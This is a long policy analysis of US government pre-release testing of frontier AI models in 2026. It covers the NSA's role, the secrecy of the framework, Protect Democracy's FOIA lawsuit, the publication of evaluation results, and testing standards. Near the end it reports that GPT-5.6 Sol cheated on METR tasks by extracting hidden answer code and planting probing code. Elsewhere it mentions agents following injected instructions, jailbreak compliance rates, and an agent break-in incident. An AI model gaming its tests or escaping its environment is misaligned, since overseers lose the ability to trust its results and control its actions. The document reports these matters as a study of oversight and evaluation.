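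OpenAI concluded on 6 August that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cyber capability, and began releasing the model 28 days later. If officials had received Astra on 6 August, a 90-day review could have kept it from trusted partners until early November. OpenAI planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, so officials could still have been reviewing Astra when the next model was ready for release.

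A month is enough to run most cyber tests, since a typical successful run through Zero Energy, the UK's hardest simulated network, took about 15 hours. It leaves much less time to investigate odd results, repeat the tests with better tools or examine the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service lists the length of the review, narrow criteria and developers who decline to join among the possible gaps in the scheme.

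### Which developers have taken part

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, its metrics or when companies would start using it. A lawsuit over the text has followed. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

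There is no public list of participants, so outsiders have to infer who has cooperated. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), a news report reposted by ChinaTechNews.com, named three developers that planned to attend a discussion of the framework on 4 August. This is weak evidence of cooperation, because a company can attend a meeting without handing over a model.

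The evidence about OpenAI is better. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and adds that the administration reportedly cleared a broad release in early July. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). This all happened before the framework was final. The evidence shows that OpenAI followed something close to the order's procedure, but not that the NSA had formally labelled GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model.

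Anthropic cooperated under much greater pressure. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, when he lifted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic also have testing agreements with CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* treats these agreements as separate from any review under an executive order, and they were in place before Trump signed his order. When a company reports that "the US government" tested its model, the NSA may therefore not have been involved.

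It is also unclear what joining commits a company to. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The order contains no such rule, but the White House's September request to keep new models from Britain's institute suggests that the framework may go further.

### Whether one official sets and applies the standard

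In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published Mingyan Liu's memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. The memo objects that the order lets the Director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. The Director could label a harmless model, which would delay its developer needlessly, or miss a dangerous one, which its developer may then release without the precautions it needs.

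The objection is stronger than the text supports. The three departments build the benchmarking process together, a point also made in the memo's detailed discussion of the order. The Director's own power comes from one sentence, which begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Under the sentence before it, the departments must "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered. "Such a determination" could therefore mean either the choice of threshold or the decision that a particular model has passed it.

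| Job | If "determination" means the threshold | If it means the label on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tests | The three departments | The three departments |
| Setting the threshold | The Director of the NSA | The three departments |
| Applying it to a model | The order names nobody | The Director of the NSA |

The grammar favours the first reading, because the threshold is the only thing the previous sentence requires anyone to determine. Tom's Hardware read it that way, reporting that the NSA would set the threshold. The second reading makes more practical sense, because somebody has to decide about each model, and a later clause refers to determining whether a model meets the designation. Hickok and the federation both follow the second reading. Under either reading, the order does not clearly make one official responsible for both setting the threshold and deciding about each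 model.

The federation still has a good point about the agency, if not about its Director. On any reading, the NSA helps to build the tests, and its staff are likely to have a large say in where the threshold goes because the agency probably knows more about cyberattacks than the Treasury or Homeland Security. Developers also judge their models against frameworks they wrote themselves. Those frameworks are public, however, so outsiders could argue about whether OpenAI had followed its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they cannot do so when the threshold is classified.

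The memo adds that secrecy may weaken the scheme by discouraging developers from joining, because they cannot see what the NSA is testing or whether it treats their rivals the same. The order partly addresses this by requiring agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company might then learn its own result, but it still could not compare it with a competitor's.

### Research centres as assessors

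The federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres run the tests instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these centres as research institutions that contractors manage and the federal government supports. Each has a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency. The memo names four that already do classified work on computing and security, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

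The agencies would write the classified tests, as they do now. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to one of the centres, and the developer would give that centre access directly. The centre's staff would test the model in an isolated environment and keep full logs. For each standard, they would report whether the model exceeded the threshold, or that the result was undetermined. The Director of the NSA would read the report and make the decision.

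The "undetermined" verdict is a useful addition because evaluators often can't give a firm answer, as OpenAI couldn't for Astra in August. Forcing a choice between yes and no would have hidden that uncertainty from the person making the decision.

The memo cites as a precedent FedRAMP, the programme under which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them. There too, the assessors report and an official decides whether to accept the risk. But FedRAMP's requirements are public, so a cloud company that thinks an assessor has made a mistake can check them, which a developer could not do if a research centre had tested its model against secret standards.

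In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists suggests a budget of $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, or a smaller pilot if the money is not available. These are rough planning figures, and the federation asks for a formal estimate. Even the lowest first-year figure is about twice what CAISSI receives in a year.

The extra time may be a bigger problem than the money. The memo accepts that another stage would slow the process but argues that the added credibility is worth the delay. But within 30 days, the Defense Department would have to assign the work, the centre would have to install and test the model and write a classified report, and the Director would have to act on it. The order partly eases this problem because developers can ask about models still under development. A centre could begin testing weeks before the 30 days started, as long as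 it tested the model again after any substantial retraining.

The centres' independence is also only partial. They take no money from AI developers and have no financial interest in whether a model is covered, which avoids the problem found among the auditors in Gujarat. But the government funds them, and the four named in the memo are sponsored by agencies carrying out the order. A centre could be relied on to report that a test was badly designed, but would find it harder to report that its sponsor had bent the rules for a favoured company. The Director could also overrule the centre, and only people with security clearance would know.

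Other proposals would move testing away from the defence agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' earlier paper, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, recommended a new research centre under the Commerce Department. The Atlantic Council article would put CAISSI in charge of evaluation and let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISSI. This would separate the tester from the enforcer more clearly than the federation's plan, although, according to the article, CAISSI is underfunded and would have to grow first.

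### The NSA as a tester

Hickok objects that the order covers only cyber risks and leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety. The threshold measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help an expert design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The usual reply is that an agency should test what it understands, and that CAISSI still examines biological and chemical risks. This is a fair defence of the NSA but a weaker one of the policy as a whole, because the order gives cyber risks a threshold, a deadline and priority access for defenders, while the other risks depend on CAISSI, a small civilian centre whose reports the White House has stopped.

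The second objection is that the NSA also breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, so it might want to use a model that discovers unknown software flaws as well as measure the danger it poses. The agency could then be tempted to keep a flaw secret instead of having it repaired. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses during the review. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security bodies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

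The NSA's defenders can reply that its hacking experience qualifies it to test models, because people who attack well-guarded networks for a living are better placed than most to recognise a model that can do the same. The order also makes the NSA part of a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair, and it makes access to models subject to requirements on their "use". Whether those requirements keep the NSA's evaluators apart from its hackers depends on agreements that the public cannot read. Nobody has produced evidence that the agency has misused a model it received for testing. If the NSA already keeps its access for evaluation separate from other operations, it could publish a rule requiring this with little difficulty.

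The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank or software company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors do can find and fix its own flaws first, and may gain commercially in other ways. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told The Register that the lack of criteria could allow officials to act against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict at the time. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic had sued.

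The administration has a case here too, because someone has to limit the list to reduce the risk of leaks, and officials may know that a candidate has been compromised when the developer does not. The text also has developers and officials choose partners together, which gives a company some say over who receives its model, though how much depends on how freely it can refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up an involuntary approval system in practice, and the Center for American Progress, which is well to its left, reached much the same conclusion. Both point to the Fable shutdown. The Commerce Department carried that out under export-control law, which the order's ban on licensing does not cover, so a developer has reason to consider the risk of similar action when deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" request.

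Published criteria would leave less room for favouritism without revealing anything about the tests. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to seek public comment and then write criteria based on what an organisation does. It cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership that CISA set up in 2021 without publishing clear conditions for membership. Most of the first members were large technology and security companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and CISA's own advisers later urged it to explain how others could join. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of covered models. These organisations are the least likely to have contacts in Washington, so they would probably gain the most from published criteria.

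### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, in Trump's first term. He has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

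The force has to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and recommend what part the federal government should play, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the force's charter, reports that it will also review how agencies learn about AI breaches, hacks and other incidents. The force is to suggest ways to improve the response under the government's existing powers.

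None of these tasks involves testing a model or changes Section 3. The NSA's Director still makes the determination, whatever it covers, and CAISSI keeps its agreements with developers. Clayton's influence is likely to be indirect. As Director of National Intelligence, he heads the group of agencies that includes the NSA, but the order does not name his office among those responsible for the tests. Bessent and Michael come from two of the three departments that built the benchmarking process, so the force's advice on federal oversight will come partly from people with a stake in the current arrangement.

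Clayton has so far emphasized speed more than testing. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, arguing that the country leading in AI will be better able to handle its dangers. Trump gave a similar reason for delaying the order in May. He later signed a version with a third of the review time.

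## Which results are published and which are kept secret

Officials who test a model must decide which results to publish. An evaluation produces several kinds of information, and some are far more dangerous to publish than others. An announcement that the NSA tested a model in August would hardly help an attacker, but a working exploit that the model wrote during the test could help a great deal.

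### The layers of an evaluation

An information hazard is true information that someone could use to cause harm. The table divides an evaluation into seven layers and lists each layer's benefits to the public and its risks.

| Layer | What publication gains | What publication risks |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | People can tell whether a model went on sale without an outside check | Rivals may learn of a model its developer has not announced |
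| Who ran it | Readers can judge the tester's skill and conflicts of interest | Thieves and foreign spies learn whom to target |
| The method | Other teams can repeat the test and correct mistakes | Adversaries may learn what defenders can detect; rivals may learn trade secrets |
| The threshold | Outsiders can check that officials hold every company to the same rule | A developer could adjust a model to finish just below it |
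| The score | Customers and lawmakers can compare models and question a decision | Criminals may learn which model would help them most |
| The test questions | Experts can find faulty questions | Developers may train on them, even by accident, which makes later scores meaningless |
| Hazardous detail, such as a working exploit | Software makers can fix the flaw; specialists can confirm that the danger is real | Someone may use it |

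Once a model is on sale, there is little reason to hide that it was tested, because confirming the test no longer reveals an unannounced model. Yet CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the US administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even confirm that they took part. In September Sam Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". If a rival says nothing, the public can't tell whether it refused a review or had one without announcing it.

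Naming the organisation that ran the test is almost as safe, as long as this does not identify individual staff. A general account of the method is usually safe too. For example, testers can disclose that they gave a model 12 attempts at a simulated network without revealing which alarms the network's defenders had installed.

Deciding whether to publish scores is harder. A criminal could use them to choose a model, but could also try the models or read the developers' system cards, which already contain cyber scores. Criminals would therefore learn little from a government score for the version on sale. They would learn more if testers had removed the safeguards or tested the model on copies of real government systems, and officials then have a better case for publishing only a broad category.

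The threshold is probably the most difficult layer. Keeping it secret makes it harder for developers to game, but also stops outsiders from checking that a favoured company faced the same threshold. The number alone reveals little, because an adversary who learned that the government covers any model that solves 60% of a secret set of tasks would still not know what the tasks were. Officials also cannot hide the threshold completely if they announce which models are covered, because outsiders can estimate it by comparing those models with others on public benchmarks.

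Test questions need to stay secret for as long as evaluators use them, but secrecy also hides bad questions from outside review. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing harmless questions once they retire them. Hazardous details should normally go only to people who can act on them, as OpenAI arranged for the software flaws that Astra discovered.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The American testing centre used to publish a lot. On 30 September 2025, under its earlier name CAISI, it released an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, and the American models with 8%. The centre also examined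 how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

These reports had a commercial use as well as a safety one, since they gave businesses a reason to avoid Chinese models. A government with a commercial interest might be tempted to choose tests that favour its own companies. But DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so researchers elsewhere could run their own comparisons and dispute any official results that looked unfair.

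### How the public reports stopped

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt to this work on 9 June 2026, in a story that Hindustan Times reprinted. People familiar with the matter said the halt would last while the government implemented the executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. The centre continued to test models internally.

This explains the timing but not why a public report would have interfered with the order. The White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together. One plausible reason is that officials were still choosing their classified tests and threshold and did not want the centre's reports to hint at them. That reason would have been much weaker after 1 August, the order's deadline for choosing both.

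Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks. In a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's new role and wanted it to work with the centre. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

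The halt was incomplete. In July, NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment by UK AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, quotes its finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. It is unclear whether officials made an exception for Chinese models or for joint work with Britain.

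In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna asked for the specific justification for blocking the centre's reports and requested answers by 1 September. He also complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to research this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate". That wording gives officials some discretion, but a policy of publishing nothing on the subject is hard to reconcile with the plan.

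ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, shows that the halt was still in force on 8 November, three months after the order's testing deadlines. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the centre.

The American government has thus published most readily about models that outsiders can examine themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's models, but only a small group can test an unreleased Astra with its safeguards off. The public would therefore learn most from a government report on such tests.

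### The framework that companies saw

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework before the White House declared it final in August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified at the time, while the framework was unclassified but not public.

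Parts of the framework soon leaked. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. At the 4 August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to those they planned to release.

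A hostile hacker probably couldn't use any of this, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer would want to know all of it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, including Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to the arrangement. Firms that were not there had no text to consider. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry feared such firms might stay out because they knew too little about the review.

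The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that the administration's defenders cited national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the outlet that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". His argument is stronger. A government can protect its tests while publishing who may apply, how long a review lasts and how it will handle a company's secrets. It can also revise a published document, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their safety frameworks.

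### Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against the concentration of presidential power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the framework's full text, records naming the companies that took part or were considered, and records of the framework's legal basis. It also covered records about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the same executive order. These were records of the terms on which companies join, which companies they are, and the law that authorises the clearinghouse.

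The requests went to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Protect Democracy asked for quick treatment because Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. GOLD EAGLE depends on that protection, which was due to expire on 30 September. Three weeks after the requests, no agency had produced a record. The cyber director's office had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

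Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and, by the end of the month, to hand over the records or justify withholding them. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on the group's website, Allen (2026) wrote that the government should test frontier models rigorously and let the public see how it does so.

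In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy seeks the rules surrounding the tests, but says it is not asking for classified information, benchmarks or thresholds. It wants the rules because it says Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and excluded companies cannot find out why they were excluded. It also compares the government with the companies it reviews. OpenAI and METR had both published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks, while independent evaluators could not find out whether the federal review tests for the same kind of failure.

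The comparison is strong but incomplete, because OpenAI was explaining an incident that was already public, and it kept control over what METR could print. A government may also want some of its tests to surprise developers. It could keep its methods secret and still announce that it tests whether agents break out of their environments.

The first documents arrived in mid-September, and the government had blacked out almost all of the 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images from the release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, could learn little from the documents except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, another White House technology official, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told him that such secrecy encourages corruption and avoidable mistakes.

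In a joint report filed with the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, records of the legal authority for both programmes, and any records given to AI companies that set out the terms of joining GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month.

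The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, written on behalf of all four agencies. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The letter included a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the index, which the next table summarises.

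| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy required by another law), 5 (privileged discussions and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners had clearance, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

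The index contains nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

This list shows that by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were telling developers which partners could have early access to a covered model. The model may have been GPT-5.6, which OpenAI gave to a small group of partners the next day. It may also have been Anthropic's Mythos 5, since the Commerce Department was deciding in late June who could use it. The government says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them, which is more detail than the executive order gives about how partners are chosen.

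### Whether the framework is classified

The claim of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The exemption does not cover all potentially sensitive information. In an unrelated case, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that an agency can use it for information that both meets the criteria of Executive Order 13526, the government's general rules on secrecy, and has been properly classified under that order.

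Officials may have classified the framework after August. The rules allow an agency to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if the agency has not officially released it and a senior official takes responsibility for the decision. The official's remark may also have been imprecise, since it referred to unclassified "things" in general. Protect Democracy relied on that remark and the text of Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified benchmarking process but not a classified framework.

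The seven pages may instead mix ordinary procedure with a few secret details, such as part of the threshold. The government would then have a good reason to black out those details, but FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. According to the letter, nothing can be separated. That seems unlikely for a document that reportedly includes rules on access logs and an assurance that open models are unaffected.

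The government also showed the framework to companies. This weakens the letter's claim that disclosure would cause "grave damage to national security" but does not disprove it, because officials may share classified information with company staff who have security clearances. It is unclear whether the people at the August meeting had clearances. The leaks to Axios do not disprove the claim either, because anonymous sources cannot declassify a document.

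Even if the government lost on Exemption 1, it might not have to release the framework, because one valid exemption is enough to withhold a passage. In *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a case about intelligence records, Exemptions 1 and 3 both depended on whether disclosure would expose intelligence activities, sources or methods, according to the Justice Department's summary. Here the government bases Exemption 3 on the 2015 law about sharing cyber threat information, so a judge may have to consider it separately. That law is meant to protect what companies tell the government, so it seems to fit customer lists better than rules the government wrote.

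Exemption 5 also fits the framework poorly. One privilege it covers protects advice and argument before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly, but the White House had announced that the framework was complete. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told The Daily Signal that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the order do not have executive privilege. The government has claimed the presidential communications privilege anyway, and a court would have to decide whether a document already shared with companies still qualifies.

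The case for withholding the other records is stronger. The May draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and government lawyers, the kind of advice Exemption 5 is meant to protect. It predates the signed order by nine days and is the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the two programmes. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find out which banks or software firms hold a powerful model before its release. That risk justifies withholding the names, at least until the model is on sale, but not the criteria for choosing the partners.

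### What Britain publishes

UK AISI shows that a government institute can publish much more without giving attackers instructions. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra gave the score and the conditions that favoured the model, so readers could see why the result might overstate the danger from the public version.

The British institute still decides which of its findings to release, and the others become public only if a developer mentions them in a system card. Because the institute needs developers to keep sending it models, it has a reason not to publish findings that would embarrass them. It has reported openly on Astra's hacking skills, but developers often present such skills as an achievement. Publishing a report that a company's safeguards were weak would be better evidence of the institute's independence.

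The joint report on Kimi K3 suggests that security concerns do not rule out all publication in the United States. CAISI put its name to a finding about the model's offensive cyber behaviour while the halt was in force. The finding was a warning to companies considering Kimi K3, and attackers could have discovered the same thing by downloading the model.

### The comparison with crash tests

People who want AI test results published often point to the US road-safety agency, which publishes its crash-test results. Buyers can compare cars, and a manufacturer with a bad result has a commercial reason to improve its design.

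The comparison with car crash tests holds better for publishing the fact of a test, the tester's identity and the score than for publishing the details. A full record of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat it, whereas nobody can use a crash report to make other people's cars more dangerous. Publishing the test itself can also make AI scores misleading. A developer that trains a model on published questions may raise its score without changing what the model would do with new ones, whereas a carmaker that strengthens a door because it knows about a side-impact test makes the car safer in similar crashes.

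A car also stays much the same after the test, while a developer can retrain a model or replace its filters overnight, so an AI score needs a date and the exact version tested. These differences are reasons to publish AI results more carefully than crash results, but they don't justify keeping secret whether a test took place.

### Publishing part of a result

One way to protect a test is to keep its questions secret and publish only the method and results. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that CAISSI developed with the company Scale AI, works this way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* covered its release in October 2026. Experts selected 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are dual-use, meaning the answers could help a legitimate chemist or someone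 making a weapon. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on obviously harmful requests.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. A typical model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This finding is a useful warning about safeguards, and the public could learn of it without seeing any hazardous questions.

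Scale's Max Fenkell said the company held the data back so that models would not have seen the questions before. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the questions are sound and the marking is fair. Scale also builds tests for private companies, so developers need to know that none of its clients can see the questions. Publishing a few harmless examples and letting independent chemists inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement would help with both problems. DualChem also appeared long after the partnership began in February 2025.

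An agency could write a short public summary of tests that are classified from the start. The summary might include the model's name, the dates, the agency, whether the model passed the threshold and whether the developer fixed the problems that testers found. A summary can mislead by leaving out the worst findings. METR dealt with this in its report on OpenAI by stating whether the omissions affected its conclusions, and a government tester could do the same.

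Officials could also brief members of Congress in private, where members can ask for the evidence behind a claim. Such a briefing would have answered some of Khanna's questions. But a legislator who learns something alarming in a classified briefing cannot repeat it to voters or show it to an outside expert. Pressure from legislators does sometimes make part of a secret public. In 2021 Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote to the heads of the intelligence agencies, and the CIA later released their letter with parts blacked out.

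Outside reviewers with security clearances could examine the tests more closely than most politicians have time to do. These reviewers could come from the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use. They could check whether the tests measure what the NSA claims and whether it applied the same threshold to every company, then publish their verdict without revealing the evidence. But the government grants clearances and could refuse them to critics. Congress could reduce this risk by appointing the reviewers for fixed terms and giving them the right to say publicly when an agency denies them access.

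## Public standards for testing methods and reports

Two honest teams can give the same model the same questions and report very different results because they set up the test differently. A method standard specifies the setup, while a reporting standard only requires testers to disclose the setup they used. Government agencies and private researchers have started writing both kinds, but most are voluntary, and the most detailed ones cover fairly simple tests.

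### What two testers have to agree on

| Choice | What a standard has to fix, or make testers state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and the date of the test |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals, filters and monitors were on or off |
| Harness | What the model could remember, and which tools it could use |
| Elicitation | The reasoning effort, the prompts and the limit on computing power |
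| Attempts | How many there were, and whether testers report the average or the best |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a success, and how to treat refusals, partial answers and cheating |
| Human comparison | Who the people were, what help they had and whether they took the same test |
| Uncertainty | How far the true figure could be from the reported one |
| Threshold | Where it lies, and how strong the evidence must be to say that a model crossed it |

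The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a network each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries. One tester could correctly report a 20% success rate, and another could correctly report that the model broke in.

### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

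The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The table shows Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

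| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the developer's memory features and no reasoning effort than it did without those features at maximum effort. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, which lacks the memory features, and almost none in the harness that has them. More effort didn't always help, as the model scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no effort as it did with a little. Readers therefore need a report to give both the harness and the reasoning effort.

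Journalists soon mixed up the two results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an investigation into Sol's low score, which found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much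 text.

OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its products, because these show what customers will get. ARC Prize defends a shared, minimal harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. Each approach is right for its purpose. Safety tests, though, are better run with whichever harness gets the best performance from the model, because an attacker will look for it too. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which takes little extra work and would be a sensible rule for other benchmarks.

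Human scores on ARC-AGI-3 need the same careful reading. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Both can be true because the score depends on how many moves a player needs as well as on whether they finish. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who completed it, so those who gave up do not lower the standard. A reader who knows only that people can solve all the games will think Sol's 38.3% is much further below human performance than it is.

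ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run its own code, and Astra built map-readers and route-planners for the games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its software.

### Cheating and other scoring problems

The scoring rule made an even larger difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

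METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the runs in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR said it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

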